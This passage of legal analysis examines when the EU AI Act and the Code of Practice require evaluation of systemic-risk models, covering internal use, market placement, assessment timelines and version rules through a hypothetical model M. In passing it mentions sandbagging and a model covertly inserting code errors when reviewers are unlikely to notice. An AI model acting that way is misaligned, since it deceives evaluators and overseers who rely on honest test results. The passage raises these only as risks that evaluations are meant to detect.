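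Research is harder to classify. If an AI company's engineers use a model to write training code for its next product, that work contributes to something the company will sell. Whether the work is *essential* depends on how strictly one reads the word. On a strict view it isn't, because the engineers could write the code themselves and the model only saves time. On a looser view, a process becomes essential once the company has organised its work around the model and could not deliver the product on schedule without it. The Commission's guidelines give no test and require a case-by-case assessment. The strict view would let a company exempt almost any use of AI by pointing out that people once did the work. On the looser view, the exception would cover very little, since most of what a business does contributes in some way to what it sells.

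The exception may not be available for the most capable models at all. The next sentence of recital 97 provides that, because of their potential harm, models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations". In its questions and answers, the European Commission treats this as a third condition for the exception: the process must be non-essential, people's rights must not be affected, and the model must not pose systemic risk. On that view, a company could never use the exception for a model like M.

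The Commission's reading makes sense of the word "always" and of the sentence's position directly after the exception, but it is not fully settled. Paragraph 53 of the Commission's later guidelines omits the third condition. This may only be because the list there covers all general-purpose models, but a provider could argue that the Commission has changed its mind. The provider could also argue from the word "relevant" that the sentence only preserves duties that already apply. "Always" must have some limit, since the Act plainly does not cover a model with no connection to the EU.

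### The exceptions for research

Article 2(6) exempts a system or model from the Act if the company "specifically developed" it and put it into service for the "sole purpose" of scientific research and development. Pistillo considers this exemption narrow because of the words "specifically" and "sole". A company that develops a model to sell and lets its scientists use it in the meantime does not meet either condition.

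The exception would matter more for a company that developed a model only for research and never sold it. For that case, Pistillo relies on recital 25, which distinguishes scientific research from product-oriented research. In the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the recital excludes product-oriented work from the Act only until the resulting system or model is put into service or placed on the market. It also keeps other AI systems used for research within the Act, so an internal model is not exempt simply because researchers use it.

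The Act does not define scientific or product-oriented research, so Pistillo borrows from REACH, the EU's regulation on chemicals. Under REACH, work is scientific research if it takes place under controlled conditions and uses less than one tonne of a substance per year. Product-oriented research includes developing products and scaling up their production. Pistillo derives two tests from this, scale and purpose. His example of scientific AI research is "model organisms", which are models that researchers train to have a flaw, such as a hidden objective, so that they can study it. Finding ways to use chips more efficiently would count as product-oriented.

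The analogy is useful for judging purpose but weak for judging scale. A language model has no obvious equivalent of a tonne, and some pure science is enormous, as Pistillo acknowledges, citing the Large Hadron Collider. The EU's data protection law also treats scientific research broadly, including technological development and privately funded work, and a company would no doubt cite that instead. Purpose is also hard to judge, since a general discovery about how models learn may become the basis of a product a year later.

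Article 2(6) depends on why the company developed the model and put it into service, so a single scientific use does not settle whether the exception applies. Disproving a conjecture in topology, one of the mathematical results of late 2026, is scientific research by any ordinary standard. But if the same model also writes code for the company's products, research is not its sole purpose. Pistillo also raises the possibility that a system could qualify for the exception while the general-purpose model inside it does not, because the article refers to "AI systems or AI models" separately.

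Companies have a better argument in Article 3(63), which excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping" before they are placed on the market. It does not require the research to be scientific. A model that writes training code is literally being used for development. The legislature probably meant models that are themselves being developed, such as prototypes, but the article does not expressly limit the exception to them.

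Recital 97 narrows the exclusion to models used for the "sole purpose" of research, development and prototyping. That supports the Commission's position if staff also use the model for legal work or recruitment. If they use it only for research, the recital seems to support both sides. The model is part of a system in service, so the company should be considered to have placed it on the market. But the company also uses the model only for research before placing it on the market, which would exclude it. The answer depends on whether internal service counts as placing the model on the market, which is the point in dispute.

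The sentence about systemic-risk models doesn't clearly settle the question either. The legislature put the research exclusion after that sentence and framed it as a limit on the definition. A provider could therefore argue that a model used only for research is not yet a general-purpose model, and so cannot be a general-purpose model with systemic risk. The Commission would reply that companies could then run their most powerful models for years without any duty to evaluate them, as long as they used them only to build other models. That is a strong policy argument, but the text supports the provider's reading at least as well as the Commission's.

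### The link to the Union

An internal model must also have some connection with the EU for the Act to apply. Under Article 3(11), a company puts a system into service for its own use only if that use is "in the Union". Access for employees in an EU office would probably be enough, wherever the company developed the model. Pistillo cautions that it is unclear how authorities will interpret "in the Union" and "on the Union market".

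He also examines two other ways the Act could apply. Article 2(1)(b) covers deployers, meaning those who use an AI system under their own authority, if they are established or located in the EU. Article 2(1)(c) covers providers and deployers outside the EU when the system's output is used in the EU. Article 2(1)(c) could apply if a company used a model in California to do research and shared the results with colleagues in the EU.

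Both routes concern AI systems, however, and bringing a system within the Act does not by itself create a duty to evaluate the underlying model. Under recital 97, that duty arises only if the company makes the system available on the market or puts it into service. Sending a research report to an office in Dublin does not give that office the system. A company could therefore considerably weaken the case that Article 55 applies by restricting an unreleased model to staff outside the EU.

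The arguments vary in strength with the way a company uses a systemic-risk model that it never releases.

| Internal use | Best argument for a duty to evaluate | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| An EU office sorts job applications with it | The use affects people's rights in the Union | The guidelines and recital 97 do not bind by themselves |
| It runs an essential part of a service for EU customers | The use is essential for a service to third parties | The guidelines and recital 97 do not bind by themselves |
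| EU staff use it as a general office assistant | The company has put its own system into service in the EU | The exception for purely internal processes, if systemic-risk models can use it |
| EU engineers use it only to write training code | The company has put its own system into service for product-oriented research | The research exclusion in Article 3(63) |
| Staff outside the EU use it only for research | People in the EU may use its output | No system is in service in the Union |

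In the Institute for Law & AI's *Announcing the Cambridge Commentary on EU General-Purpose AI Law* (2026), the commentary's general editor, Christoph Winter, says that many of the most consequential provisions on these models "admit of more than one reasonable interpretation". The rules on internal use fit that description. Until the Court of Justice decides a case, a company that keeps a model to itself can reasonably dispute the duty to evaluate it, especially if it uses the model only for research.

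### M in January 2027

Suppose that on 11 January 2027, six weeks after pre-training ends and seven weeks before launch, M's provider gives M to its engineers, some of whom work in Dublin. The engineers use M to help build its successor, through a coding tool that can edit the company's training code and start small training runs.

M's provider has notified the Commission and plans to sell M in the EU, so it cannot easily rely on the arguments about models that stay inside a company. The Commission would treat the use of M in January as part of the model's lifecycle and expect the provider to assess the risks of that use. As a signatory to the Code, the provider has also promised to go ahead only if it judges those risks acceptable, so it needs some evidence for that judgement before 11 January. Wider user access and new tools are among the trigger points in the Code, so a lighter-touch evaluation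 would be the natural minimum.

That evaluation should focus on what M could do in its new role. The Code lists the ability to automate AI research and development among the sources of systemic risk, and the large developers already have thresholds for it. Pistillo quotes Anthropic's 2025 threshold, the ability to "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher" at the company. The provider should test M with the same tools and permissions that the engineers will give it, since a model that can only answer questions poses less risk than one that can change training code. A sensible evaluation would also check whether M inserts errors into code when reviewers are unlikely to notice.

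It is harder to say whether the provider must complete the *full* assessment by then. The Code ties that assessment to the placing on the market, which the provider expects to happen on 1 March. But if recital 97 applies to the coding tool, the provider places M on the market on 11 January, when it puts the tool into service in Dublin. The full assessment and the evaluation that recital 114 calls for before the first placing on the market would then both be due seven weeks earlier. The Framework would be due by 28 December instead of 15 February, though M's provider already confirmed it in October. And because a company can place a model on the market only once, the public launch would no longer count as the placing.

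This would be awkward, because companies would have to finish their most thorough tests on an unfinished model before their own engineers could use it for everyday work. M's provider can argue that the engineers use M only for development, so Article 3(63) applies and M has not yet been placed on the market. That argument is reasonable as long as M is used only for research and development, but it becomes much weaker if the Dublin office also uses M to review job applications. The provider could reduce its legal risk by limiting M to engineers outside the EU until the full assessment is complete, but this would not make M safer.

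The provider might also cancel the launch in February and keep M for its own researchers. In its questions and answers, the European Commission bases its argument that duties apply during development on the model being "intended for" the market. That would no longer be true of M, so the Commission would have to rely on the contested arguments about internal use. A company could try to exploit this by claiming from the start that it had not decided whether to release a model, though sales plans or talks with customers would undermine the claim.

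Cancelling the launch may also mean that there is no Model Report on M. In Measure 7.1 of the Code, signatories commit to describe in that report how they have used a model, including in "the development, oversight, and/or evaluation of models". If M goes on sale, its provider must therefore tell the AI Office about the work in January.

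## A new model is launched in the EU

Companies release models in stages, through previews, partner programmes and launches in one region at a time. The EU evaluation deadline depends on the first stage that counts as placing the model on the market, which may come weeks before the public announcement. Recital 114 calls for evaluation before that stage, and signatories of the Code commit to completing a full assessment by then.

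### Routes to the market

In paragraph 53 of its guidelines, the European Commission gives examples of placing a general-purpose model on the market. Apart from the internal uses discussed above, a provider does this when, for the first time on the Union market, it:

- offers the model through an API or a cloud computing service;
- releases it in a software library or package;
- uploads it to a public catalogue or repository for download;
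- supplies a physical copy, or copies the model onto a customer's own servers;
- builds it into a chatbot on a website or into a mobile app in an app store.

These are only examples, and the Commission expects a case-by-case assessment.

The full assessment is due before the model's first release in the EU, whichever route that release takes. If M's provider added M to its chatbot for EU users on 22 February 2027 and opened the API on 1 March, the assessment would be due before 22 February. Calling the chatbot version a preview would not change the deadline, because the Act has no separate category for previews. The Act also covers free supply if it is part of a commercial activity.

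Access for a few partners is harder to classify. In paragraph 57, the Commission considers a model to be on the market once its developer first makes it available to "a downstream actor" in the Union, and a single business customer fits that description. The provider could argue that its partners are only testing the model, which Article 2(8) exempts unless the tests take place in real-world conditions. A security firm that attacks M in an isolated environment and reports the results is clearly a tester. A bank in Frankfurt that uses M for a month to find and fix flaws in its own software looks much more like a customer, even if it sends feedback.

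Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), an announcement of 9 June, describes an example of limited access. Anthropic released Fable 5 for general use and gave Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted, to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. On the Commission's broad reading of "model", these are two versions of one model, so the general release of Fable 5 would have placed it on the market regardless of the limits on Mythos 5. If Anthropic had released only Mythos 5, when the model was placed on the market would have depended on whether any of the partners were in the EU and what they did with it.

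The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* lists restricting access to vetted users as an example of a safety mitigation, which suggests that limited releases are not exempt from the assessment.

A launch outside the EU does not start the EU deadlines, but another company can start them by building the model into a product it sells in the EU. Suppose M's provider launches M in the United States on 1 February 2027. An American software company builds M into its accounting program and begins selling the program in the EU on 10 February. Under paragraphs 58 and 59 of the guidelines, M is then on the EU market from 10 February, and M's provider is responsible for it.

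The provider can avoid this only by excluding distribution and use in the EU "in a clear and unequivocal way", including use in products meant for the EU. The software company would then count as M's provider and would have to evaluate a model that it may be able to access only through an API. A provider that launches outside the EU first should therefore put the exclusion in its terms from the first day, or finish the full assessment before its first launch anywhere.

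### The full assessment, step by step

The full assessment in Measure 1.2 of the Code has four steps.

1. **Identify the risks.** Signatories must always consider four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of human control over the model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people's beliefs or behaviour. They must also look for other systemic risks, for example to public health or fundamental rights. For each risk, they write scenarios describing how the harm could come about.
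2. **Analyse each risk.** The signatory collects information that does not depend on the model, such as research literature and records of past incidents. It evaluates the model, works out the pathways to harm, and estimates how probable and how severe the harm would be.
3. **Decide whether the risks are acceptable.** The signatory applies criteria from its Framework. For the four compulsory risks, these must include measurable tiers based on the model's capabilities, with at least one tier that the model has not reached. The signatory must leave a safety margin, because tests can miss abilities and safeguards can fail.
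4. **Mitigate and reassess.** If the risks are not acceptable, the signatory adds safeguards or better security and starts again from the first step.

One scenario for M might be a criminal group using it to break into hospital networks. The provider would study how such groups work now, test M on realistic networks, and estimate how much more damage the group could do with M's help. If M reached a tier that the provider considered unacceptable without safeguards, the provider might add a filter that blocks requests for help with attacks. The provider would then reassess the risk, with testers trying to get past the filter.

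As with internal use, a signatory may launch the model only if it judges the risks acceptable under Measure 4.2. If the risks are unacceptable, or it can foresee that they soon will be, it must take measures before proceeding. These include holding the model back or restricting access to it, adding mitigations, and doing another round of assessment.

The signatory both writes and applies the criteria. The AI Office can challenge the criteria, which it sees in the Framework, but the Code does not make a launch conditional on the Office's approval. The Model Report may reach officials on the day of the launch, so the Code does not guarantee them time to review it beforehand. A signatory with lenient criteria could therefore follow the procedure and still release a model that others would consider dangerous.

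### How these evaluations differ from those in training

Unlike the lighter tests during training, the evaluations in a full assessment must meet the standards in Appendix 3 of the Code. Measure 3.2 also requires open-ended testing, in which testers look for unexpected behaviour without a fixed list of questions.

Appendix 3 first requires scientific rigour, which has three parts. Internal validity means a result is accurate within the test, for example because the testers used enough samples and kept the test questions out of the training data. External validity means the result is a good guide to the model's behaviour outside the test. Reproducibility means other people can get consistent results with the same data and methods.

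Testers must also make a serious effort to bring out everything the model can do, which the Code calls elicitation. They might give the model more computing time, better tools or additional fine-tuning. They must at least match the skill of the people who might misuse the model and the tools it will have in the planned products. They must minimise the risk of sandbagging, where a model performs below its real ability in tests. Testers should have access, where appropriate, to the version with the fewest safeguards, because a model's refusal to help with a weapon is weak evidence of what it could do if someone removed its safeguards.

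The safeguards need their own tests, including deliberate attempts to defeat them. The more the decision to launch relies on the safeguards, the more thorough these tests need to be. A modest test of the filter would be enough if M were too weak to help a criminal group even without it, but the provider would have to test the filter much more thoroughly if it were the only reason for considering the risk acceptable.

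Finally, qualified evaluators from outside the company must also test the model. Under Appendix 3.5, they must have no financial, operational or management dependence on the signatory. The Code doesn't specify whether a fee creates financial dependence. An ordinary fee probably does not, since few evaluators could work for free, but an organisation that earned most of its income from one developer would be hard to call independent. To protect the tests, the signatory may not store or analyse the evaluators' inputs and outputs without their permission.

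Signatories do not need outside evaluators if the model qualifies as similarly safe to, or safer than, one they have already assessed, or if they searched early and could not find qualified evaluators. In the second case, they must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risks are acceptable.

### Time for testing and reporting

Appendix 3.4 of the Code requires enough time to design or adapt the evaluations, fix errors in them, run them and analyse the results. It gives a minimum of 20 business days as an example of a suitable period for most risks and test methods, so a signatory may allow less time if it can justify doing so. Outside evaluators must have adequate time on the same basis. The appropriate period depends on how new the method is. A familiar automated test may take days, while a study that recruits volunteers to see how much the model helps them could easily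 need more than a month.

The Code also gives 20 business days as an example of how long a public call for evaluators might stay open. A provider with existing evaluation contracts can skip the call. But a provider that starts looking a week before launch and finds nobody cannot easily claim to have searched early.

The signatory must give the AI Office access to an unredacted Model Report by the time it places the model on the market, with redactions only where national security law requires them. Among other things, the report contains:

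- a detailed justification for considering the risks acceptable, and the foreseeable conditions under which it would no longer hold;
- all evaluation results relevant to understanding the systemic risks, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation;
- a description of the access and other resources that testers received;
- any available reports by the outside evaluators, as far as confidentiality allows.

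A signatory may deliver this report up to 15 business days late if the AI Office considers that the signatory is acting in good faith. It must then supply an interim report without delay, with its justification for going ahead and any information about material changes in the wider risk landscape, such as a new training technique. The interim report need not include the detailed test results. The signatory must still finish the assessment before launch.

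Working backwards from 1 March 2027 and ignoring public holidays, M's provider would have the following calendar.

| Date in 2027 | Event |
|---|---|
| Monday 4 January | A public call for evaluators opens |
| Friday 29 January | The call closes after 20 business days |
| Monday 1 February | Evaluations start |
| Monday 15 February | Last date for confirming the Framework before launch (M's provider did so in October) |
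| Friday 26 February | Evaluations end after 20 business days |
| Monday 1 March | M launches, and the Model Report or interim report is due |
| Monday 22 March | A delayed Model Report is due |

This calendar is too tight to be sensible. It leaves one weekend to choose evaluators, agree contracts and check their security, another to decide whether M's risks are acceptable, and no time for the fourth step of the assessment. To leave room for two weeks of work on safeguards and a second 20-day round of tests, the provider would have to start the first round on 21 December 2026 and the call on 23 November, six days before pre-training ended.

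M will also keep changing while the evaluators work. If post-training continues until mid-February, the evaluators who start on 1 February will test an early snapshot, but customers will receive a later version. The provider then needs evidence that the results still apply to that version. If the later training changed only M's tone, a few quick checks might be enough. If it taught M to use hacking tools, the provider should repeat the cyber tests.

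### Two launches in autumn 2026

Anthropic, a signatory, launched Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on Monday 9 November 2026. They are again one model with two sets of safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology allow the company to offer Fable to all users, while organisations must apply for access to Mythos. The decision to release Fable therefore depends heavily on its safeguards, and the Code requires the most thorough safeguard tests in such cases.

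If 5.2 came from the same large pre-training run as its predecessor, the Commission would treat the launch as an update to a model already on the market. The Code's rules for changes could still require a full assessment before the launch.

Anthropic published its results at or very near launch. Two days later, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz reviewed the model's system card. His review, *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), lists sections on METR's report on the model's capabilities, testing by the UK's AI Security Institute, and the model's behaviour during pilot use. At least two outside organisations had therefore tested the model.

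The timing of the tests is less clear. Anthropic's launch notice reports results from "prerelease testing", which places that work before 9 November but doesn't show how long it lasted. A list of outside testers doesn't show how long they had either, or whether they tested the version that went on sale. A 20-day evaluation would have had to begin by 12 October to finish on the Friday before launch. The AI Office should be able to check this for signatories because the Model Report must describe the resources that testers received, although the Code does not expressly require the report to include test dates.

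One exercise in the system card, quoted by Mowshowitz, shows how much work a serious evaluation can involve. Participants worked on two scenarios with Mythos 5.2, and most said they could not have completed the task within 16 hours without it. Graders estimated that people without the model would need 15 working days to reproduce the submissions, compared with 8.4 days for an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.5. Yet no submission scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic had to recruit the participants, give them time with the model and have graders judge the work. This is difficult to fit into a few days unless the company prepares the exercise before the model is ready.

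Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic's decision that the model had not reached its next biology threshold, but he wants to know what result would have changed it. He disagrees with its decision on one of the autonomy thresholds, citing METR's estimate that AI is speeding up research at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9. These thresholds come from Anthropic's voluntary policy, but his objection about biology would be serious under the Code, which requires tiers to be measurable. If nobody can tell in advance which score would stop a launch, pressure to release can influence the decision after the results come in.

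Meta launched Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full four weeks earlier, on Monday 12 October. Unless Meta has signed the Code since early 2026, the Code's time limits do not apply to it directly, although Article 55 does. If Meta had signed the Code and launched in the EU on 12 October, it would have had to start a 20-day evaluation by 14 September, and a delayed Model Report would have been due on 2 November.

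Meta's *Introducing Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full* (2026) presents the two models as its most capable so far, built to carry out personal and professional tasks as agents. *Meta outlines Muse Wonder safeguards for AI agents acting on your behalf* (Pogorelec, 2026), published the day after the launch, covers the protections. A full evaluation report on Muse Wonder is harder to find, although Meta may have published one. In *Scaling how we build test advanced AI*, Meta promises Safety & Preparedness Reports that will cover evaluation results, the reasons for deployment decisions and remaining limitations.

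Meta's earlier models give some idea of the likely timing. Meta launched Muse Spark on 8 April 2026, and its *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* (2026) is dated 28 April, 14 business days later. An earlier version may have existed, and a public report is not the same as a Model Report for the AI Office, but a gap of that length would just fit within the Code's 15-day extension. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* is clearer about the order of events because it separates interviews with the model before deployment from those during deployment.

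Meta had not announced whether it would publish Muse Wonder's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Constantin (2026) writes in *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier* that this choice determines how Meta files in Europe. It would make little difference to whether Meta must evaluate the model. Under the European Commission's guidelines, open-source models are exempt from some documentation duties and from appointing an EU representative, but these exemptions don't apply to systemic-risk models. A frontier model such as Muse Wonder is very likely to be one. Publishing the weights would have more effect on what the assessment covers, because Meta could not recall them once people had downloaded them, and users could retrain the model to remove its safeguards.

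### Do launch dates squeeze testing?

Critics often complain that AI companies fix the launch date first and leave testers whatever time remains after training. If M's post-training overran until Friday 12 February, for example, ten business days would remain for testing the final version. Postponing the launch would solve the problem, but the sales team may already have promised the model to customers, and a competitor may be about to release its own.

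The pace of releases makes the complaint plausible. Anthropic announced Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, dated the system card for Opus 5 to 24 July, and launched Fable 5.2 on 9 November. Fable 5.1 came in between, and Anthropic describes another set of "pre-deployment evaluations" in its system card. At this pace, a company has little time to spare if a test goes wrong. The tests were not necessarily rushed, because different teams can work in parallel and a company can begin testing one model before it has launched the last.

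Companies can reply that each assessment can build on earlier ones. Measure 1.2 of the Code applies the recitals' principle against duplicating assessments to "parts of the model's previous systemic risk assessments". M's provider could reuse its risk scenarios, literature review and testing software. It could also reuse results from January if M had not changed in a relevant way since then.

However, a quick automated test from M's training can replace a full evaluation in February only if it met the standards of Appendix 3. Measure 1.2 refers to earlier assessments of the same model, whereas the recital is broader and might support reusing work on an earlier model. But a recital is a weak basis for skipping a test when the Code has a separate procedure for similarly safe models.

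Meta and Anthropic already build on earlier assessments. Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety and Preparedness Report* (2026) covers a targeted set of evaluations and concludes that the safeguards Meta had deployed for Muse Spark remained adequate. Among other things, Meta had checked that the new model still refused requests for help with hazardous work in chemistry and biology. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 compares the model with Fable 5, which Anthropic had judged to pose very low alignment risk, the risk of harm from a model acting against people's intentions. Anthropic found Opus 5 no more capable overall and saw no new concerning alignment properties.

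Comparing a new model with its predecessor works well when the new model is weaker, as with Opus 5. It works less well for a series of models that each improve a little, because steps that look small can add up to a large change. Mowshowitz doubts that Anthropic's method for biology would detect a decisive step in advance. A provider can reduce this problem by also comparing each model with a fixed threshold, which is one purpose of the tiers in the Code.

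The reply therefore justifies shorter preparation more often than fewer tests. M's provider can write its scenarios, hire its evaluators and try out the tests on snapshots in December and January, so ten days in February are enough to repeat the most important tests. But M comes from a new pre-training run and is likely to have abilities the provider has not measured before. If the provider cannot judge the risks acceptable based on the February results, Measure 4.2 requires it to postpone the launch.

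## A successor is built on the same pre-training run

M's provider will probably keep training M after the launch in March 2027. It can make several products from the original pre-training run by fine-tuning the model, adding reinforcement learning or compressing it. It may sell them as M 1.1 or M 2, or under an unrelated name. Recital 114 calls for evaluation before a model first goes on the market, so the deadline for testing each product depends on whether it is legally a new model or another version of M.

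### One run, one model

Under the European Commission's broad reading of "model" in paragraph 23 of its guidelines, everything a provider develops from one large pre-training run is the same model. This holds whatever the product is called, whether the work is done before or after release, and whether the provider does it or pays a contractor to. The Commission sets no limit on the amount of further training, the gain in ability or the time taken, so a provider could keep building on M until 2030 and still have only one model on the market.

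According to a footnote, fine-tuning for specialisation and "other post-training enhancements" come after the large pre-training run, so they produce versions of the model from that run.

The Commission wanted a broad and simple rule because models are hard to tell apart, but it could have drawn a simple line elsewhere, for example at each commercial release. Its choice makes more sense given the duties in paragraph 24, which require a provider to keep its documentation up to date and assess systemic risk throughout the model's lifecycle. Because one lifecycle spans successive releases, those duties always apply to the work done between them.

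A court could disagree with this rule and decide that a provider's own fine-tuning can create a new model. Recital 97 of the Act says that models "may be modified or fine-tuned into new models", and it doesn't distinguish between changes by the provider and changes by anyone else. The Commission quotes this sentence only where it discusses outsiders, although the word "may" gives it some room to defend its reading. Providers have little reason to challenge the rule, since it usually suits them. A company that builds on a provider's model might have more reason, because the Act lets it complain to the AI Office about the provider's infringements.

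### The rule the AI Office first proposed

In April 2025, the AI Office's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* proposed to divide a provider's work into many more models. Another large pre-training run would always produce a "distinct model". So would a large enough modification of an existing one, even if the original provider made it. The AI Office suggested two thresholds for these in-house changes:

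- about 3×10^21 FLOP for the duties of all general-purpose models, such as documentation;
- about 3×10^24 FLOP, a third of the threshold in Article 51, for the duties of systemic-risk models. Above this level, the AI Office would presume a significant change in systemic risk.

Anything smaller would be a version of the same model.

At its pre-training pace, M's cluster would pass the lower of these thresholds in under a minute and the higher one in about 13 hours. So almost any serious round of reinforcement learning would have created a distinct model, which would have needed its own risk assessment.

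The AI Office warned that this part of its proposal was especially likely to change, and the final guidelines dropped both in-house thresholds. The compute test now applies only to parties other than the original provider. The law firm Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) compares the two texts and describes later work by the original provider as "never a new model".

Under the draft, each distinct model would have had its own first placing on the market, so recital 114 would have set a firm date for evaluation before every major upgrade. The final rule counts fewer upgrades as new models, which is easier for providers but removes that recurring deadline. The AI Office had also planned for the Code to specify when a version that doesn't count as a distinct model needs a new risk assessment. That part of the plan survived, and it now matters much more.

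### Sorting six products

Suppose that M's provider has six products in preparation. The table applies the Commission's reading.

| Product | Result | How clear is it? |
|---|---|---|
| M 1.1, which the provider fine-tuned for office work | Version of M | Settled |
| A reasoning version, after 2×10^26 FLOP of reinforcement learning | Version of M | Settled |
| A quantised copy, which stores M's weights less precisely to save memory | Version of M | Settled |
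| A small model distilled from M | Version of M or new model | Open |
| A merge of M's weights with weights from another run | Version of M, of the other model or of both, or a new model | Open |
| A model from a fresh pre-training run | New model | Settled, unless the run starts from M's weights |

The reasoning version still counts as M, even though its extra training uses 40% as much computation as M's whole pre-training run and it may solve problems that M could not. Reinforcement learning after pre-training is an ordinary post-training enhancement, and the Commission sets no upper limit on how much computation it can use. That would hold even if this stage used more computation than pre-training.

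Distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller "student" model to imitate a larger "parent", is a harder case. The European Commission names the technique as one of its reasons for reading "model" broadly, and a student that learns from M's answers in a sense depends on M's run. But if the student starts with random weights and learns from trillions of words, its training also looks like a foundational run of its own. In the annex on counting computation, the Commission excludes the compute used to train a parent "whether or not the parent model coincides with the concerned model". It evidently expects parent and student to be the same model only sometimes, but it gives no test for when they are. It would be sensible to decide by the origin of the student's weights, treating a student that begins as a cut-down copy of M as a version of M and one that begins with random weights as a new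 model.

Whether the student counts as a version of M or as a new model can determine whether it is a systemic-risk model. It is one automatically if it counts as a version of M. If it counts as a new model, it has its own compute total, which excludes M's training but includes the compute M uses to generate private training data for the student.

Training a student with 40 billion parameters on 5 trillion tokens takes 6 × (4×10^10) × (5×10^12) = 1.2×10^24 FLOP. M has 2 trillion parameters and needs about two operations per parameter to generate each token, or 4×10^12 FLOP. If M generates 1 trillion of the tokens, that adds 4×10^24 FLOP, and the total of 5.2×10^24 stays below the threshold. If M generates all 5 trillion, the total rises to 2.1×10^25, and the student is itself presumed to be a systemic-risk model. Discarded text also counts, so if M generated 3 trillion tokens and the provider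 kept only the best trillion, the total would be 1.3×10^25.

Merging raises a different problem because the merged model comes from two runs. Read literally, paragraph 23 would place it in both lifecycles. On merging, the annex only requires the provider to add up the computation behind all the weights it combined. A merge of M with a model from a 2×10^26 run would therefore count as 7×10^26. That total confirms that the merge is a systemic-risk model, but it doesn't determine whether the merge counts as M, which is already on the market. If the other weights came from another company, the provider would also be an outsider modifying that company's model. Merging two fine-tuned copies of M avoids these problems because both come from the same run.

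Under the final guidelines, a lifecycle begins with a large pre-training run, so the product of a fresh run is a new model. This was explicit in the AI Office's draft but is only implied in the final text. A run that starts from M's weights is harder to classify. Suppose the provider trains M on another 20 trillion tokens, using 2.4×10^26 FLOP. Like a foundational run, this uses a large amount of data and improves general abilities. But M already had those abilities, and "any subsequent development" by the provider belongs to the old lifecycle. The second argument seems stronger, so the product is probably a version of M rather than a new model.

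### When an outsider does the training

The European Commission applies a different rule to a company that independently modifies someone else's model. The company becomes the provider of a new model if its modification significantly changes the original's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission treats further training that uses more than a third of the original model's training compute as an indicator of such a change.

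The contrast is clear for a model smaller than M, such as one whose base took 3×10^25 FLOP to train. A third of that is 1×10^25 FLOP. The next table compares two amounts of further training under the draft and final rules.

| Further training | Who does it | April 2025 draft | Final guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5×10^24 FLOP | Original provider | Distinct model | Version |
| 5×10^24 FLOP | Outsider | New model | No new provider |
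| 1.5×10^25 FLOP | Original provider | Distinct model | Version |
| 1.5×10^25 FLOP | Outsider | New model | New model |

Using 1.5×10^25 FLOP and the same data and method, the two companies could end up with identical weights. The original provider's result would count as a version of its existing model, while the outsider's would count as a new systemic-risk model. The outsider would have to notify the Commission and take on the duties of Article 55. Recital 114 would also call for an evaluation before the outsider's release, because that would be the new model's first placing on the market.

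This makes sense as a way to allocate responsibility, though it looks arbitrary as a description of the technology. The original provider knows how it is changing its own model and already has a duty to assess the result. According to the Commission, that provider cannot reasonably foresee how a very large modification by someone else will change the risk. Unless the outsider becomes a provider, there may be nobody responsible for evaluating the modified model.

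To reach the threshold, an outsider has to use a third of the original compute, which means training the same model on about a third as many tokens. For M, that is 14 trillion tokens, or 1.7×10^26 FLOP, far more than ordinary fine-tuning requires. The Commission chose a relative threshold because training on the same additional data takes more computation for a larger model, and it accepts that few modifications currently reach it.

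If the outsider doesn't know the original compute and cannot estimate it, the threshold for a systemic-risk model drops to a third of 10^25 FLOP, or about 3.3×10^24. For M, that is a fiftieth of the threshold that applies when the compute is known. An outsider that used 10^25 FLOP on M would be a new provider if M's compute were secret, but not if M's provider had published the figure.

It may also be unclear who has modified the model. Many developers let customers fine-tune a model through an API, where the customer supplies the data and the weights stay on the developer's servers. The Commission decides such cases individually and considers that control over the weights may be important. On that basis, M's provider would often count as the modifier and would be responsible for the customer's copy as another version of M.

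The outsider's duties are also somewhat uncertain. Orrick summarises them as limited to the modification, as recital 109 provides for general-purpose models. In the guidelines, the Commission explains how this limit applies to documentation, copyright and the training-data summary, but does not repeat it for systemic-risk duties. In its April draft, the AI Office had said the outsider must do a new risk assessment of the modified model. This is still the more workable reading for evaluations, because testers can't measure what a modification can do separately from the model it modifies.

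### The first placing happens only once

M first goes on the EU market on 1 March 2027. Suppose its provider releases the reasoning version on 1 September. Customers see this as a launch, but legally M has already been on the market for six months. The wording in recital 114 about evaluating a model before it is first placed on the market therefore does not cover the new version. The provider also does not have to notify the Commission again within two weeks, because M's classification has not changed.

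The case for testing the reasoning version before its release must rely on other texts. The duty of continuous assessment still applies. The Commission also expects more thorough measures before "key decisions", and releasing a much stronger version is almost certainly one of them. Signatories of the Code have a more definite duty, because they commit to completing a new full assessment before releasing certain deliberate changes.

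A non-signatory could more plausibly argue that light tests before the September release, followed by a thorough evaluation in October, meet its duty to assess risk continuously. The Commission has the better argument, because a late evaluation does little to mitigate risk. But it would have to rely on the purpose of Article 55 and its own guidelines, whereas for the March launch it could cite explicit words in the Act's recitals.

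This could reward a provider for launching a weak version first. The provider could evaluate a weak version of M in March, sell it, and release the strong version in June, after the clearest deadline had passed. Few companies would plan their products around a recital, and the continuous duty would still apply. Even so, the rule on versions needs a supplement like the Code's because of this incentive.

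The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* deals with the problem partly through its definition of "model". The glossary recognises that one model may have many versions, such as those with different fine-tuning, tools or safeguards, and it gives the word a different scope in different contexts:

- In risk assessment, "model" generally covers all the versions that together create the systemic risk. These include the most advanced versions, the same versions with few or no safeguards, and the versions that people use widely.
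- In comparisons between models, it means a single version.

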